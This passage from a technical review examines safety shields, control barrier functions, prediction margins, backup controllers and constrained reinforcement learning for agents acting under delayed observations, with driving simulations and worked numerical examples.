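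If a combination of observed state and pending actions leaves no permitted action, the algorithm withdraws the earlier actions that would lead to it. A state that has no permitted action under any list of pending actions is uncontrollable at this delay and at every longer one, so the algorithm deletes it before it increases the delay by one step. Cano Córdoba illustrates this on a 7 by 9 grid with two forbidden cells, where the agent and an opponent take turns moving a robot by one cell. Every permitted cell is controllable with a delay of one or two steps, but with a delay of three, four cells near the forbidden ones no longer are.

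Finally, the shield needs a rule for choosing among safe actions when it replaces a blocked one. The rule can score states by the longest delay under which they remain controllable, or by the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state, and prefer higher scores. Because the present state is unknown, the shield averages the score over all the states the robot could be in. This average treats every sequence of moves by the environment as equally likely, which is rarely true, but the error can't make the shield unsafe because the score only affects the choice among safe actions.

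Deleting lost states early saves time, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of stored actions. Cano Córdoba therefore also derives shields that store only some of the actions taken during the delay. The time needed to compute them grows exponentially with the number of stored actions but only linearly with the delay. These shields are more cautious because they have to keep the agent safe whatever the missing actions were.

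### The driving tests

The researchers tested their shields in CARLA with its standard driving software, which they modified to drive recklessly. Each step of the game lasted 0.5 seconds, and the delay ranged from zero to three steps (1.5 seconds). In one scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights, and the shield controlled only one of them. In the other, a shielded car approached pedestrians at a crossing.

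Without delay, the shielded car at the junction braked once and kept braking until the danger had passed. With longer delays, the shield made it brake earlier and intervened over a longer period, often switching on and off several times. This happened because the shield allowed for the worst the other car could have done since the last observation, and then a new observation showed that the other car had not done it. The researchers varied the positions and speeds in several dangerous situations, and the shielded car avoided a collision in all of them. They do not give the number of runs.

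The time needed to compute each shield rose steeply with the delay:

| Delay | 0 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars at a junction | – | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

These times are harmless in themselves, because the computation takes place before the car drives. The problem is that each extra step of delay multiplies the time by about 3.5. With steps of 0.1 seconds instead of 0.5, the same 1.5-second delay would contain 15 steps, and at this rate the computation would take about 18 years. The model of the junction is also very simple, with four variables (the position and speed of each car) and three actions. The variables already give about 1.1 million states, and three pending actions raise this to 31 million combinations.

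To keep the game finite, the researchers allowed only positions 2 m apart and whole-number speeds in metres per second. A real car does not stay on this grid. At 5 m/s, for example, it covers 2.5 m in one step, so the model has to round. To compensate, the researchers made the game pessimistic about acceleration and braking. The pedestrian game still occasionally reached states with no permitted action, which they attribute to discretisation errors. The mathematical guarantee did not apply in those states, although the car never violated the safety specification.

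A shield can only prevent the events that its specification describes, so the specification matters as much as the model. In its published form, the junction game counts two cars as colliding when they are equally far from the junction. This rule forbids harmless states, such as both cars being 50 m away, but permits one car to be at the junction while the other is 2 m from it, even though a car is longer than 2 m.

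*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends shields to enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Such a shield has to store past positions, just as a delay-resilient shield stores pending actions. The algorithm also saves time in a similar way, by deleting histories that break the speed limit before it checks acceleration. In the paper's game, the controller has access to the current state, so a version for delayed observations would have to store both past positions and pending actions.

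### Control barrier functions

A shield needs a finite list of states, but positions and speeds vary continuously. For continuous systems, engineers can use a control barrier function, a function h of the state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the simplest version, the filter permits an action u only if

$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and on the boundary h can't fall any further. Of all the actions that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the agent's proposal.

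Suppose a robot drives towards an edge, and the action is its speed u. If h is the distance to the edge, the condition becomes u ≤ γh. With γ = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 2 m/s when it is 2 m from the edge and at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away. Now suppose observations arrive one second late. If the robot was 2 m from the edge in the last observation and has driven at 2 m/s since then, it is now at the edge, but a filter that uses the old distance still permits 2 m/s.

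Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, solve this with predictor feedback. Their filter evaluates the condition at the predicted state $\hat x$, which includes the effect of the pending actions:

$$\dot h(\hat x, u) \ge -\gamma\, h(\hat x)$$

Molnar and colleagues analyse a delay in execution, but the calculation is the same for late observations if the delay is constant. In the example, the filter subtracts the 2 m of pending movement from the last observed distance and stops the robot. Molnar and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the prediction is exact and the actions already pending when the filter starts, which it can't change, do not cause a violation.

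If the prediction can be wrong by up to e, an engineer can either accept that the system may go beyond the safe set or add a margin. Molnár and colleagues, in their work on epidemics, calculate how far it may go. If the prediction error changes the filter's action by at most q, the system stays inside a larger set in which

$$h(x) + \frac{q}{\gamma}\,\|g\| \ge 0$$

where g measures how strongly the action affects the limited quantity. For the robot, g is 1 and q is γe, so the robot can go e metres past the edge. An error of 30 cm allows it to go 30 cm too far. Adding a margin instead means subtracting the largest effect of the error from the condition. For the robot this gives

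$$u \le \gamma\,(\hat h - e)$$

where $\hat h$ is the predicted distance. The filter now treats the edge as if it were 30 cm closer, and the robot stays on the right side of the real edge.

Molnar and colleagues simulated an automated car following a human-driven one, with a one-second delay between command and effect; they give 0.5 to 1 second as typical for passenger cars. A filter without prediction violated the safety condition even when the car in front drove at a constant speed. A filter that predicted the automated car's own motion, and assumed that the car in front would keep its speed, satisfied the condition until that car braked. A third filter allowed for braking of up to 2.5 m/s² during the delay, and satisfied the condition when the car in front braked at 2 m/s².

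If the other car can brake at a rate ā during a delay τ, the prediction of its speed can be wrong by āτ and that of its position by āτ²/2. In steady traffic, the filter therefore keeps an extra distance of

$$\frac{\bar a \tau^2}{2} + \frac{\bar a \tau}{\gamma}$$

With γ = 3 per second, as in the simulation, the margin is 2.1 m for a one-second delay and 6.7 m for a two-second delay. Better training would not reduce this margin, because it doesn't come from the car's own model.

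### Barrier functions that include the motor's limits

A barrier function defined on the state alone can require more braking than the car can deliver. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the filter correct the action's rate of change. The action then becomes part of the state the filter monitors, so a second barrier function can represent the limit of the brakes.

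Let v be the filter's correction, b the effect of v on the rate of change of h, and a the smallest effect that keeps the system safe when the prediction is exact. The condition with prediction error is

$$b \cdot v \ge a + \mu(h)\,\|b\| + \sigma(h)\,\|b\|^2$$

Both μ and σ are positive and shrink as h grows, so the margin is large near the boundary and almost disappears far inside the safe set. The system stays in the safe set as long as q ≤ μ(0), where q is the largest error the wrong prediction causes in the action's rate of change. If q is larger, the system can leave the safe set but stays in an enlarged version of it, which grows with q.

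Kiss and colleagues tested this in a simulated car with a delay of 1.2 seconds. The car was driving at 20 m/s with a target speed of 24 m/s, 105 m behind a car travelling at a steady 14 m/s. The braking limit was 1.96 m/s². Without prediction, the filter reacted too late and the car broke both the distance limit and the braking limit. With an exact prediction, it met both. The team then set the predictor's delay to 0.6 seconds, half the true value. The car broke the distance limit without the margin and met both limits with it.

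The distance limit here can be broken without a crash, because it includes a gap of 1.8 seconds, the braking distance and another 3 m. The paper lists the values of μ(0) but gives no value for q in this run, so the simulation does not show whether the guarantee applied or the margin happened to be large enough. The researchers have not yet tested the method on physical hardware.

### How the margin uses up the permitted actions

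In these examples, someone chose the size of the error. For a learned model that forecasts recursively, the error recursion gives a bound on the error. The bound below uses a one-step error of 0.01 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.1. The filter needs a slightly larger margin than this bound because it must predict one more step to include the effect of the new action.

Take the system x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), and suppose x has to stay between −1 and 1. If the prediction of the next state can be wrong by m, the filter must keep the predicted value between −1 + m and 1 − m. The permitted actions then form an interval of width 2 − 2m:

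| Delay | Largest error in the estimate of the present | Largest error in the next state (m) | Width of the interval of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 8 steps | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.73 |
| 16 steps | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.19 |
| 24 steps | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 25 steps | 0.98 | 1.09 | none |
| 32 steps | 2.0 | 2.2 | none |

At 24 steps, the agent effectively no longer has a choice of action. At 25 steps, the filter can't certify any action as safe, even when the estimated state is exactly in the middle of the safe range. An accident still isn't certain, because real errors are often far below the bound.

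The filter runs out of permitted actions sooner when the motor's force is limited. If u can't exceed 0.3 in either direction, the motor can bring the system back from anywhere in the safe range when there is no delay. But with a delay of 16 steps, the filter permits no action once the estimate of x exceeds 0.81.

Two safety limits can also conflict. In the cruise-control example, the distance limit may require the car to brake harder while the other limit requires it to brake less. Each limit bounds the correction from one side, and adding margins moves the two bounds towards each other. Kiss and colleagues warn that limits which are compatible without margins may therefore become incompatible with them, and they give a formula for checking this in advance.

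An engineer could use a smaller margin based on measured errors, for example one that covers 99.9 per cent of the errors in a test after Δ predictions. The guarantee does not cover the remaining 0.1 per cent, and it depends on the test resembling the situations the agent will face. Such a compromise is unavoidable if the random disturbances have no upper limit. In the single-number system with a growth factor of 1.2, a margin of three standard deviations rises from about 10σ at a delay of five steps to 28σ at ten, and errors still occasionally exceed it.

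### Slowing down, stopping and backup controllers

The simplest way to make room for a margin is to slow down early, and the agent has to do this while it still has permitted actions. With a one-second delay, the car in the braking example needs 33.75 m to stop from 15 m/s, but only 12.2 m from 7.5 m/s.

A backup controller can ensure that at least one safe action always exists. It is a simple strategy, such as full braking, that engineers can analyse more easily than a neural network. Before the filter permits an action, it checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety after it. If the filter later finds no other action it can permit, it carries out the backup plan from its last successful check. With delayed observations, that plan must start after the pending actions and work from every state the system could be in.

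Molnar and colleagues mention a related technique, the backup set method, for systems with limited motors. Like predictor feedback, it simulates the system forward, so if the two share a model, an error in it can affect both the forecast and the backup plan. For safety-critical systems, Alves Neto recommends combining a policy that allows for delay with a backup controller or a barrier function.

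Stopping is a good backup only if the stopped state is safe. The remotely driven vehicle that stopped whenever it lost its connection caused rear-end collisions, and a two-wheeled robot such as a Segway falls over if its motors stop. In Molnar and colleagues' simulations, a Segway had to avoid a moving obstacle. Without delay, it leaned back and passed underneath. With delay, the filter made it approach, reverse to gain space and then lean forward to pass underneath, so it kept moving throughout.

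Sending no command also calls for caution. The buffer that Wen and colleagues tested applies a zero action when the planned sequence runs out. In the single-number system, a zero action lets a displacement grow to two and a half times its size within five steps. A shield avoids this mistake because it treats standing still like any other action. In one test of *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, a simulated child chases the robot around a grid, and the shield can't rely on standing still because the child would run into the robot.

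### What constrained training guarantees

Safety can also be part of the training, through a limit d on the expected sum of safety costs. Alves Neto describes a common method that turns this limit into a price. With R for the return and C for the total safety cost, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big)$$

and the algorithm raises the price λ while the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. This needs no explicit model of the system or bound on the prediction error. If training includes the delay, the agent experiences the violations that the delay causes, even when they happen many steps after the action responsible.

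The result applies to an average under the conditions of training. Suppose a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip. The delay is short on 95 per cent of trips, with a crash risk of 0.1 per cent, and long on the other 5 per cent, with a risk of 15 per cent. The average risk is

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.15 \approx 0.0085$$

so the policy meets the limit, although about one in seven trips with a long delay ends in a crash. A separate limit for each range of delays would expose this. If long delays become twice as common after training, the average rises to 1.6 per cent and the policy breaks the limit without having changed.

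The agent usually violates the constraint while it is still learning, because the algorithm raises the penalty on safety costs only after they have exceeded the limit. The agent also has to match each safety cost to the true state, as it does with rewards.

Alves Neto's survey rates the safety guarantees of safe reinforcement learning as "strong", but that category includes both constrained training and filters such as barrier functions, which provide different guarantees. Constrained training limits unsafe behavior only on average, so it is better suited to reducing how often the agent needs its filter than to replacing the filter.

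*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shielding in a task without delay, where an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents with a shield that blocked actions above a set risk had few violations and earned high rewards early. The unshielded agent had no cost constraint, so the experiment shows only that a shield improves on training for reward alone.

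### Whether worst-case methods are too cautious

Shields and margins protect against events that seldom happen, and this lowers the agent's performance. In the grid with the child, the robot collected treasures for 2,000 steps in each of 100 runs. With the shield that kept the robot furthest from unsafe states, increasing the delay from zero to three steps reduced the robot's average score from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised the average number of interventions from 91 to 122. The test doesn't show how much of this loss comes from excessive caution, because even an ideal agent would do worse with delayed observations.

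Caution can also create risks that the model leaves out. The junction game has two cars and no traffic behind them. The shield's early and repeated braking is safe in that game, but a driver following closely might not expect it.

Among worst-case methods, shields are the hardest to scale because they rely on a list of states, and no algorithm could list every possible camera image. A shield can instead use a few variables that matter for safety, such as distances and speeds, while the agent uses the full image. Those variables still have to be extracted from the image, and an error in extracting them gives the shield a wrong observation. Barrier functions avoid the long list of states and require solving only a small optimisation problem at each step, but an engineer has to find a suitable function h and a valid bound on the error.

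Worst-case methods and softer guarantees can both fail when their assumptions are wrong. Defenders of worst-case methods can reply that a softer guarantee depends on accurate probabilities, and that the car pulled out at every junction because its model understated the risk. This is a strong argument against relying on a learned model's own risk estimates. However, the pedestrian shield also relies on an assumption, that people move at no more than 2 m/s. Someone running at 4 m/s covers 6 m in 1.5 seconds, twice the distance the shield allows for. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) likewise warns that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the model has the wrong structure.

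*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) falls between these extremes. It estimates a range for each transition probability from data and keeps the risk below a chosen threshold even for the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee holds with high confidence, and the agent's return recovers as more data narrows the ranges. The method does not address delayed observations. Under delay, each pending action would add another uncertain transition, so the range of possible risks would probably widen as Δ grows.

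A practical advantage of worst-case assumptions is that an agent can check them while it runs. It can measure its speed, delay and prediction error and compare each with the assumed maximum, whereas confirming a crash risk of 0.1 per cent takes thousands of trials. Each new observation reveals the true state from Δ steps ago, which the agent can compare with the forecast it made at that time. If the error exceeds the bound, the filter can widen its margin and the agent can slow down. Because this check comes Δ steps late, the bound has to leave enough room for the agent to stay safe for Δ more steps after the first forecast that breaks it.
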